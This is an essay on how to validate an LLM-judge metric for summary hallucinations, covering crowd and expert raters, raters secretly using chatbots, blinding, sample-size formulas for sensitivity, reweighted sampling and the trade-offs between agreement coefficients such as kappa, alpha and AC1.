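Schmidtová and colleagues compared the LLM judges' marks with those of the Prolific workers. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons. On the shorter descriptions it made 298 marks, while the two sets of human raters made 144 and 161. The o3-mini model marked very few errors, but most of its marks were accurate. Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution of error types. They conclude that LLMs are unreliable judges for this task. GPT-4o's nonsensical reasons support that conclusion for GPT-4o, but disagreement with such poor human labels is weak evidence against the other two models. If more than half of the human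 marks were wrong, a judge that marks fewer errors than people may well be more accurate. Both o3-mini and Gemma 3 also passed the attention check that most workers failed.

The researchers also conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with longer inputs and potentially subjective judgements. Their evidence is strong against hiring crowd workers on approval rates alone, but weaker against using crowd workers in general, because nobody had to pass a test before starting and, with only eight highlights each, workers had little chance to improve.

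*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes a stricter approach with much longer sources, including Chinese web novels and EU legislation. A specialist first rated summaries of 20 sources, and candidates on Prolific then rated the same summaries. Candidates qualified if their scores correlated with the specialist's by at least 0.65 on each of four qualities, and only 167 of 787 did. During the main study, the researchers checked agreement after every 20 items, sent reminders when it fell, repeated 5% of the items to check each rater's consistency, and excluded raters whose scores drifted away from the others'. The final alpha was at least 0.70 for every quality and every dataset.

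That figure is partly due to the exclusions, and the raters scored whole summaries from 1 to 5, which is easier than checking each claim. The study shows that crowd workers can rate long texts consistently if a team turns away four in five candidates. There is little evidence that they can find a single unsupported sentence in a summary of a 300-page report.

### Raters who use language models

Raters can now paste the source and the summary into a chatbot and submit its rating as their own. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the metric, the study will partly measure the consistency of that model's ratings instead of the metric's agreement with human judgment.

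In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of LLM use, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. The true rate could be higher, since careful use leaves few traces, but researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to respond. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

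The recruiting platform seems to matter. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 84% of 49 MTurk participants as LLM users. None of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses, but about 41% of the MTurk participants did, which may mean that they were working together.

Both studies concern written answers and surveys, so their rates may not carry over to pass/fail ratings. The detection methods don't carry over, because the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast work, and a pass/fail rating contains no writing to examine. Attention checks don't help much either. A worker whose LLM notices that the Hudson River isn't in Dubai will pass, so keeping only the workers who pass could even raise the proportion of LLM users.

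Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for labels that come without written text. The team first gets its own LLM verdict on each item. A rater then gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same item, and loses a point if that verdict matches the colleague's on a different item that the LLM labelled the same way. Someone who copies the LLM will match the colleague about as often in both comparisons, so the points cancel out. A careful rater gains points overall by agreeing with colleagues on the items the LLM got wrong.

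The method identified simulated cheats in existing sets of human labels, which doesn't show how many real raters cheat. It is also awkward for a validation study because it assumes that people notice things the LLM misses, and the study is meant to test whether they do. If the LLM is nearly always right, careful raters will score close to zero too, because they have few of its mistakes to agree on.

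Preventing raters from using chatbots is more promising. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting, which slows cheating but doesn't rule it out. If the raters are its own employees, the company can explain why a chatbot's verdict would ruin the comparison, give them enough paid time to search, and ask them to report any chatbot use without fear of a penalty.

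### Hiding the system and the metric's verdict

Raters may be more lenient with a system they admire, so they should not know which system wrote a summary. Wallace and colleagues hid the names of their five systems and showed the summaries in random order. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also did not tell raters that one of the six candidate summaries was written by a human. If the company compares an old and a new version of its system, it should remove file names and formatting that could reveal the version.

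Hiding the metric's verdict from raters is even more important. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of model suggestions in a preregistered experiment. They had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The main set had 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

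Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this influence. The suggestions did not save time, although the groups that saw them felt more confident.

The researchers then scored the models against each set of human labels. The average F1 was:

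| Model | Against unaided labels | Against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' own labels were the same in both columns. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, full consensus among five people also rose from 8% to 38%, so no one would have noticed the problem from a high agreement score.

The effect on the company's raters could be smaller, because choosing themes is more subjective than checking a claim against a source and the participants were not experts. But it would have to be far smaller to be harmless, because a validation study is meant to measure this agreement.

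Some evidence also suggests that people make better decisions after seeing a model's arguments. In *DeepFact*, the specialists later acted as auditors. When a model's answer differed from the current label, the model had to supply evidence, and a specialist decided which answer was better supported. Over four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Unlike many of the themes, those tests had definite answers, and the auditors compared two sets of reasons instead of approving a single suggestion.

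Re-examining only the labels that the metric disputes biases the result. Suppose the company's judge agrees with the reference labels on 170 of 200 summaries. Reviewers go through the other 30 and decide that 10 labels were wrong. Agreement rises from 85% to 90%, and it could not have fallen, because the reviewers checked only labels that disagreed with the judge. If the judge and the raters made the same mistake on 10 of the 170 summaries they agreed on, this review would miss those errors, and correcting them would bring agreement back down to 85%.

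The company should therefore calculate its main result from labels that the raters settled without seeing the judge's verdicts. If it then wants to correct the labels, reviewers should examine both the disputed summaries and a random sample of those on which the judge and the raters agreed, without knowing which are which or which verdict came from the judge. The company can then publish the agreement figures from before and after the review.

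## Choosing which summaries to rate and how many ratings to collect

Even perfect ratings apply only to the kinds of summary that the raters saw. If the company samples only answers about short warehouse reports, it can't learn from the study how the metric performs on a 300-page inquiry report. The sample should match the queries employees ask, the reports they ask about and the version of the system they use. The simplest way to do this is to draw summaries at random from the system's log.

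Published benchmarks rarely offer such a match. Dai and colleagues list 15 recent ones, and about half contain only news articles. They cite work showing that entailment and question-answering metrics had rank correlations with human judgements of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Metrics that generate questions often start from the names in a text, and a tool that recognises people and places may miss the important terms in a specialised field. The summaries are also too uniform, because researchers often give every system the same request, whatever the reader's purpose or preferred length. Length matters because shorter summaries compress more and are harder to evaluate.

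### Samples that are too easy

SummEval has few unfaithful summaries. According to Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, 81.6% of its 1,600 summaries have the top consistency score of 5, which leaves about 294 with lower scores for distinguishing good metrics from bad ones. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts the share at 89% by majority vote, presumably because a majority can give a 5 even when some raters don't. A judge that always answered 5 would match 89% of those labels. The same paper proposes weighting each summary by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that rare scores count as much in total as common ones.

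The ceiling also affects comparisons between systems. Many of SummEval's systems copied sentences from the article, and MiniCheck, which checks whether the source supports each sentence, gave seven of the 16 systems a perfect score, so it could not rank those seven against each other. Katwe and colleagues prefer their own metric, CHI, for ranking systems because its scores vary even among faithful summaries. But CHI's correlation with the human consistency ratings was only 0.25, compared with 0.35 for MiniCheck. CHI's correlation with the relevance ratings was 0.70, so much of the extra variation probably reflects something other than hallucination.

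A sample can also be too easy because the systems in it differ too much. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that papers typically reported an improvement of about 0.5 points in ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100. It used Kendall's tau to test whether differences that small agreed with human ratings. Tau is 1 if the metric and the raters put every pair of systems in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

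| | SummEval | Bhandari and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, all pairs of systems | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1, pairs at most 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.0 |

ROUGE's respectable overall figures came mostly from pairs of systems that clearly differed in quality. BERTScore showed the same pattern, falling from 0.77 on all 120 SummEval pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. The exact values for close pairs are uncertain, because that fifth contains only about 24 pairs and the human ratings may not reliably separate such similar systems. If the company wants the metric to choose between its current system and a slightly better version, it needs to validate the metric on versions that close in quality.

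For this kind of comparison, the metric should score far more summaries than the raters do, because automatic scoring takes little effort. Both datasets have human ratings for 100 articles from a test set of 11,490. When Deutsch and colleagues averaged each system's metric scores over the full test set instead of those 100 articles, the variance of the averages fell by around 99%. The confidence intervals for the correlation with human ratings narrowed by 51% on SummEval and 16% on the other dataset. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the human ratings, so scoring still more summaries would not have helped much. Scoring summaries without human ratings doesn't help estimate sensitivity, which requires a human verdict on every summary counted.

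### How many failures a random sample contains

Sensitivity is the share of summaries that human raters fail that the metric also fails, so only the summaries that raters fail count toward the estimate. If raters would fail 10% of the company's summaries, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 failures, although chance could easily make it 12 or 28. If they would fail 2%, the sample would contain about four.

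If the metric catches 14 of 20 failures, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. If it catches three of four, the interval runs from 30% to 95%, so the estimate is almost uninformative. These are Wilson intervals, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for small samples of pass/fail data, based on simulations. The paper's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

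The number of failures needed for a given precision is:

failures needed = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) ÷ *L*²

Here *S* is the expected sensitivity and *L* is the acceptable margin on either side, at 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 0.7 and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 81 failures. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of summaries to draw:

| Prevalence of failures | Failures in 200 summaries | Summaries needed for 81 failures | Cost with two raters |
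|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 20 | 810 | $12,150 |
| 2% | about 4 | 4,050 | $60,750 |

The costs assume 15 minutes per rating and $30 an hour, as before. Specificity is much cheaper to estimate. With 180 sound summaries in a sample of 200, an estimated specificity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

The calculation comes from medical testing, where *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* presents it as Buderer's formula. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, which evaluates a test for respiratory infections, shows the same imbalance. With an expected sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95%, a margin of 5 points and a prevalence of 10%, the researchers needed 1,383 participants for sensitivity but only 82 for specificity. The 10% was an average over many infections, and the study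 could still have had too few cases of the rare ones, so the plan added stored and artificially prepared samples.

A team that looks only at overall agreement may not notice that its sample has too few failures. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could find the faulty sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones. An LLM that flagged nothing would have agreed on 94.5%. A single human judge agreed with the majority on only 87% of pairs but found 47% of the faulty ones. For a company that wants to stop bad summaries, a judge like the human is better despite the lower agreement.

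Reporting results separately for each type of report or query requires even more summaries. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a human check of 200 responses from a safety benchmark that had too few examples in most categories to give reliable estimates for each. If the company wants to know the metric's sensitivity to within 10 points on both financial reports and safety reports, it needs about 81 failures for each type of report.

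The sample can be smaller if the company only wants to know what share of its summaries fail. A statistical correction can then combine the raters' verdicts with the metric's verdicts on the rest of the log. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = *n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of summaries that people rated, *N* is the total number that the metric rated, and *ρ* is the correlation between the human and metric ratings. With 200 human ratings, 5,000 summaries and a *ρ*² of 0.4, the result is about 325. The paper recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system compared, but only for estimating averages. If 10% of summaries are failures, 30 summaries contain about three failures, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity.

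### Adding likely failures

To avoid rating thousands of sound summaries, a team can run a lightweight entailment model over the whole log and rate more of the summaries with low scores. This finds more failures per hour, but the sample no longer resembles the log, so the team has to weight each rated summary by the number of summaries it represents.

In this invented example, the log has 5,000 summaries, a screening model flags 500 of them, and the raters judge 100 from each group, drawn at random:

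| | Flagged by the screen | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the log | 500 | 4,500 |
| Summaries rated | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 45 |
| Failed by the raters | 50 | 4 |
| Of those, failed by the metric | 40 | 2 |

Without weights, the metric caught 42 of 54 failures, a sensitivity of 78%. With weights, the log contains an estimated 50 × 5 + 4 × 45 = 430 failures, of which the metric caught an estimated 40 × 5 + 2 × 45 = 290, or 67%. The unweighted figure is too high because the sample over-represents failures that the screen also finds, and the metric does better on those. Weighting changes the share of summaries that fail even more, from 27% of the sample to an estimated 8.6% of the log.

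Reweighting removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate precise. Each of the four failures in the unflagged group counts for 45, so if the metric had caught three of them instead of two, its estimated sensitivity would rise from 67% to 78%. The standard error is about 12 points. A purely random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 11 points, even though it would contain only about 17 failures. Oversampling produced more failures but no more precision because the screen missed 180 of the estimated 430. It works much better when the screen flags nearly all the failures, or when more of the ratings go to the unflagged group.

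A random sample is the safest basis for the main estimate. I would also add likely failures, mainly to find out what kinds of error the metric misses. The team can keep the two sets separate in the spreadsheet but shuffle them together for the raters, who might otherwise expect faults in one batch. It should not pick all the added summaries from those the metric flagged, since that would leave out every failure the metric missed.

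Reweighting is possible only if the team knows each summary's chance of selection. Hand-picked complaints, planted errors and benchmarks of deliberately hard cases such as FaithBench can't be weighted this way, so sensitivity on them can't be converted into sensitivity on the log. Sampling by difficulty need not distort the mix of easy and hard documents, however. Bhandari and colleagues sorted their test set into five equal bins by the average metric score of each document's summaries and drew four documents from each bin, repeating this with five metrics to reach 100 documents. Because they drew equally from bins of equal size, easy and hard documents appeared in roughly their true proportions.

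*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the summaries and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other LLMs on each. People then rate the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. On 15 datasets, including SummEval, the method reduced the average error in the estimated correlation with human ratings by 18.7% compared with one random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. The gain depends on the judge's agreement with other LLMs varying across subsets in much the same way as its agreement with people. The estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be right on average. That may be acceptable for a quick check, but a team that wants to publish a sensitivity with a confidence interval should choose summaries at random.

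### More summaries or more raters

With a budget of 600 ratings, the company could have one rater judge each of 600 summaries or three raters judge each of 200. Findings on which is better conflict. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings modelled on five datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They compared an ideal model, whose answers followed the same distribution as people's, with a slightly worse one, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish the two. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

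The number of raters needed per item depends largely on the measure. Many raters are useful for learning how opinion divides on each item, but less useful if only the majority verdict counts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that extra raters helped more with measures of average error, while extra items helped more when counting which model did better on each item. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studied explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, found that one or two raters per item gave the lowest error for most budgets.

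The company needs more than one rating per summary because failures are rare, so a single rater's mistakes can make up a large share of the "fail" labels. It doesn't need ten, because there is usually a right answer about whether a source supports a claim. Suppose a rater misses 20% of bad summaries and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Among 600 summaries, 60 of them bad, the rater correctly fails 48 bad ones and wrongly fails 27 sound ones. More than a third of the "fail" labels are then wrong, and a perfect metric would appear to have a sensitivity of only 64%, because it would flag only 48 of the 75 summaries labeled "fail".

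If three such raters make independent mistakes and the majority decides, about 93% of the "fail" labels are right, but 600 ratings cover only 200 summaries, 20 of them failures. The verdicts would be the same if two raters judged every summary and a third judged only those on which they differed, because two matching votes already make a majority. With these error rates, the two raters would differ on about 12% of summaries, so 600 ratings would cover about 283 summaries. Real raters tend to overlook the same subtle errors, so the labels would be somewhat worse than this calculation suggests.

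### Several summaries of one source

Two summaries of the same report are not independent evidence. If a report has a confusing table, the system may misread it in every answer and the metric may miss the error every time. SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles, so they reveal less about new articles than 1,600 summaries of different articles would. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

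effective summaries = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of summaries, *m* is the number per source, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same source. If the company rates five summaries of each of 40 reports and *r* is 0.2, its 200 summaries provide about as much information as 111 independent ones.

The confidence interval should reflect this. In one method, Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly draw a new set of source documents from the sample, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time with all the summaries of those documents. Drawing individual summaries instead would make the interval too narrow.

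Ratings by the same person are also linked, because a strict rater is strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reanalysed toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch with its raters, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Teams should therefore record who gave each rating and avoid having one pair of raters judge everything.

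It is usually better to cover more topics or reports than to rate more items from each. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a shared task in which systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence of an answer. Raters checked only the first passage cited for each sentence so that the budget would cover more topics. Long reports are a partial exception, because a rater who has just searched 300 pages can check a second summary of the same report faster. If the second summary takes half as long as the first and *r* is 0.2, rating two summaries per report gives about 11% more information per hour than rating one.

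### Separate summaries for tuning and testing

Developers usually improve a judge's prompt by looking at its mistakes, and choose a cut-off by trying several. If they then test the judge on the same summaries, the result will overstate its performance. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 20 failures, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 70%. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that the best one catches at least 17 of the 20, an apparent sensitivity of at least 85%. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

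Arawjo advises tuning the judge on a completely separate set and considers it a form of cheating to make even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements. The company can use its pilot summaries for tuning, since it has already excluded them from the main study. It should split the material by report, so that a table the developers studied during tuning doesn't reappear in the test.

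Planted errors are also useful here. Dai and colleagues recommend testing metrics in stages, starting with whether they detect serious errors deliberately added to good summaries. If a prompt misses an invented date, for example, it isn't ready for the test set. The next stages use existing human ratings of systems that vary in quality, then new ratings of current systems that are close in quality. The last stage covers individual summaries and subtler faults. Each stage needs more human work than the one before, so a team can reject a poor metric before paying for hundreds of ratings.

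If the developers change the prompt after reading the errors on the test set, those summaries become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones. When failures are as rare as 2%, a new test set needs many summaries to include enough failures, so it makes sense to draw extra summaries at the start and leave them unread.

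## Measuring agreement among the raters

Before comparing its judge with the raters, the company needs to know how consistently the raters applied the guideline. Suppose two raters judge the same 200 summaries for hallucination without conferring:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

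The two raters gave the same verdict on 180 of the 200 summaries, so their *raw agreement* is 0.90. That is only 0.10 above the minimum possible, 0.80, given that each rater failed 20 summaries. Even if they had never failed the same summary, they would have agreed on 160 passes.

### The main coefficients

Agreement coefficients allow for this by comparing raw agreement with a baseline:

coefficient = (raw agreement − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

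The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than the baseline. The coefficients differ mainly in how they set the baseline. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the shares of summaries that raters A and B marked as fails, and *p* is the share of all verdicts that are fails.

**Cohen's kappa** is for two raters who judge the same items. Its baseline is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same failure rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the other's:

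baseline = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Here that is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

**Fleiss' kappa** allows more than two raters, who can differ from one summary to the next as long as every summary gets the same number of ratings. Raw agreement becomes the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the summaries. With three raters, a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as one third. The baseline uses the pooled failure rate:

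baseline = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Suppose three raters judge 200 summaries. All three pass 164 and all three fail 8. Only one rater fails each of another 20, and two raters fail each of the remaining 8. Raw agreement is 0.907, the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.48.

**Krippendorff's alpha**, the coefficient used in the riSum study, also works when some ratings are missing or the scale has more than two points. For pass/fail verdicts with no missing ratings, it uses the same pooled baseline with a small correction for sample size. In the two-rater table it is about 0.45. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with complete data. The two are nearly equal when both raters fail the same share of summaries, but they can differ otherwise because kappa's baseline uses each rater's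 own failure rate instead of a pooled one.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of "yes" answers, so it can be higher when those rates differ more. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare sets of 100 items on which two raters agree 60 times. When the raters say "yes" to 60 and 70 items, kappa is 0.13. When they say "yes" to 60 and 30, it rises to 0.26, although one rater now says "yes" twice as often as the other. A study should therefore report how many summaries each rater marked as failing.

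**Gwet's AC1** works for two or more raters and has a very different baseline:

baseline = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For the two-rater table, chance agreement is 0.18, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who invented AC1, presents it in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. The paradox is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high.

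### How rare failures change the result

It also helps to measure agreement on each verdict separately:

agreement on fails = 2 × summaries both raters failed ÷ (A's fails + B's fails)

This is the chance that a summary failed by one rater was also failed by the other, averaged over all the "fail" verdicts. Agreement on passes works the same way. The table below gives the running example and two other sets of 200 summaries. In all three, the raters disagree on 20 summaries, 10 in each direction.

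| | Running example | Even split | No shared fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 170 | 90 | 180 |
| Both fail | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on passes | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement on fails | 50% | 90% | 0% |

Because of the *prevalence effect*, kappa falls from 0.80 in the even split to 0.44 in the running example, although the raters disagree equally often in both. When half the summaries fail, unrelated verdicts would match 50% of the time, so 90% agreement is a large improvement. When a tenth fail, they would match 82% of the time, which leaves much less room for improvement.

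Graded scales have the same problem when nearly all the scores are similar. In *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), two raters scored the relevance of 30 short summaries of what online communities are for, from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores to 90% of the summaries, but kappa was 0.00. AC2, the version of AC1 for graded scales, was 0.94. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), alpha for the coherence of written justifications was −0.04 even though 92% of paired ratings were within one point of each other on a 0–10 scale. The raters hardly disagreed in practical terms, but their ratings give little evidence that they could tell good justifications from bad ones.

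### Which coefficient to trust

Supporters of AC1 see kappa's fall as a flaw. Kappa's baseline treats every verdict as a possible lucky match, but two careful raters can agree on an obviously sound summary without luck. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, as if by tossing a fair coin, and that half of those guesses match. He estimates the share of items with a guess as 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the AC1 baseline is 2*p*(1 − *p*). AC1 may also have a practical advantage, since *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

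Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same failure rate *disagree*. This estimate shrinks as failures become rarer, so for the same raw agreement, AC1 rises while kappa falls. AC1 can be high even when there is no real agreement about which items fail. If two raters each marked a random 10% of summaries as failures without reading them, we would expect a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. In Vach and Gerke's most extreme example, two raters each give the rarer verdict to 10% of items but never to the same item, and AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

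Gwet has also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true" value defined within his own theory of guessing, so it is unsurprising that AC1 came closer to it. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one verdict dominates. That is a drawback in a study of hallucination. In the table's last column, the raters never fail the same summary, yet B is about 0.90 and AC1 is higher than in either of the other columns. The company needs to know whether its metric catches bad summaries, and kappa and alpha show that these raters don't agree on which ones are bad.

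Chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa depend heavily on a few failures. If one rater passes everything, kappa is exactly 0 even if the other rater fails only one summary in 200. This happened in some samples in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used social media comments to track harms from AI. A kappa of 0 here doesn't show that the raters are careless, because the sample contains too few failures to tell.

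By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa in the running example is about 0.24 to 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.88 for the even split. Agreement on fails depends on only the 30 summaries that at least one rater failed, and its interval is roughly 32% to 68%. For more than two raters, Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula many researchers and software packages use for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. Resampling the source documents, as Deutsch and colleagues do, avoids that formula and accounts for having several summaries of the same report.

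The safest course is to publish the full two-by-two table, along with agreement on passes and on fails. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. With three raters, the equivalent is the number of summaries that received zero, one, two and three "fail" labels. If there is room for only one figure besides raw agreement, I would choose agreement on fails, because estimates of the metric's sensitivity depend on the "fail" labels.

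### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers translate a coefficient into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

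The other common standard comes from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. He also says the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. Papers that quote only the 0.80 figure tend to leave this out.

Neither set of numbers is derived mathematically. In the running example, the same verdicts show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke therefore advise against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

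Some papers apply Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1. For *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark about locating events in videos, a second person repeated the quality-control decisions. Overall raw agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.879, which the paper describes as substantial to near-perfect by Landis and Koch's standards. For the surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the decisions were only to accept or reject, the surgery figures imply a pooled kappa of only about 0.1 to 0.3, depending on rounding, which Landis and Koch would call "slight" or "fair".

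James notes that some researchers consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective or complex tasks. For the company, the consequences of a kappa of 0.44 matter more than the word used to describe it. If half of one rater's fails would pass with the other rater, a single rater's "fail" labels are too unreliable for estimating sensitivity.

### Agreement in published studies

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, recalculated alpha for each of the four qualities in SummEval:

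| | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Experts, consistency with the source | 0.80 |
| Experts, fluency | 0.59 |
| Experts, relevance | 0.40 |
| Crowd workers, each of the four qualities | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Experts compared with crowd workers, highest of the four | 0.25 |

The experts' agreement was twice as high on whether the source supports a summary as on whether the summary selects the important content. The crowd workers' agreement was nearly the same for all four qualities, which fits the earlier evidence that they were rating an overall impression.

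The experts' figures probably overstate their agreement, however. Fabbri and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.41 for the experts' first round, when they worked independently. In a second round, the experts could see one another's ratings as they rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures most likely come from these revised scores, so 0.80 is not a realistic target for people who work alone.

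In *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), three crowd workers checked each sentence of 2,025 summaries for factual errors, with an average alpha of 0.60. Matching important facts to summary sentences gave an alpha of 0.58. In a third task, raters decided whether each proposed "key fact" was correct and important. They accepted 2,509 of the 2,673 facts, and because the labels were so uneven, the paper reports AC1 for this task, with a value of 0.88. This value can't be compared with the two alphas. If 8% of the individual votes were rejections, for example, it would mean a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of only about 0.3.

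Agreement on factual errors also depended on the type of text. Alpha was 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations but 0.49 for government reports and 0.42 for medical papers. The company's long internal reports are probably more like the last two. The raters were also not fully independent, because they saw an LLM's verdict and reasons for each sentence. When Lee and colleagues only highlighted relevant passages, alpha was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when they added the LLM's verdict and to 0.63 when they added its reasons. The raters rejected 19% of the errors the LLM flagged, so they weren't simply copying it. But some of the increase must come from two raters following the same suggestion, and the study doesn't show how much came from that and how much from better checking.

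In *SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two trained raters judged 100 machine-written search queries, each describing a half-remembered scientific paper, on a scale of 0 to 2. They gave the top score in 92.5% of the relevance ratings and 94.5% of the ratings for clear wording. These percentages are not agreement rates; agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.21 for relevance and −0.03 for wording.

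The published figures are enough to reconstruct the raters' verdicts. Nobody gave a 0, so each query got a 1 or a 2:

| | Relevance | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters gave 2 | 87 | 89 |
| Both gave 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Raters differed | 11 | 11 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Fris and colleagues reasonably suggest that the skewed ratings may explain the low kappa for relevance. The reconstructed table also shows a pattern that can't be seen from kappa or the 92.5% figure: the raters agreed on only two of the 13 queries that either of them marked down for relevance, and on none of the 11 marked down for wording. Yet AC1 is slightly higher for wording than for relevance. The ratings support the claim that most of the queries were good, but they would be a poor basis for testing whether a metric can find the bad ones.

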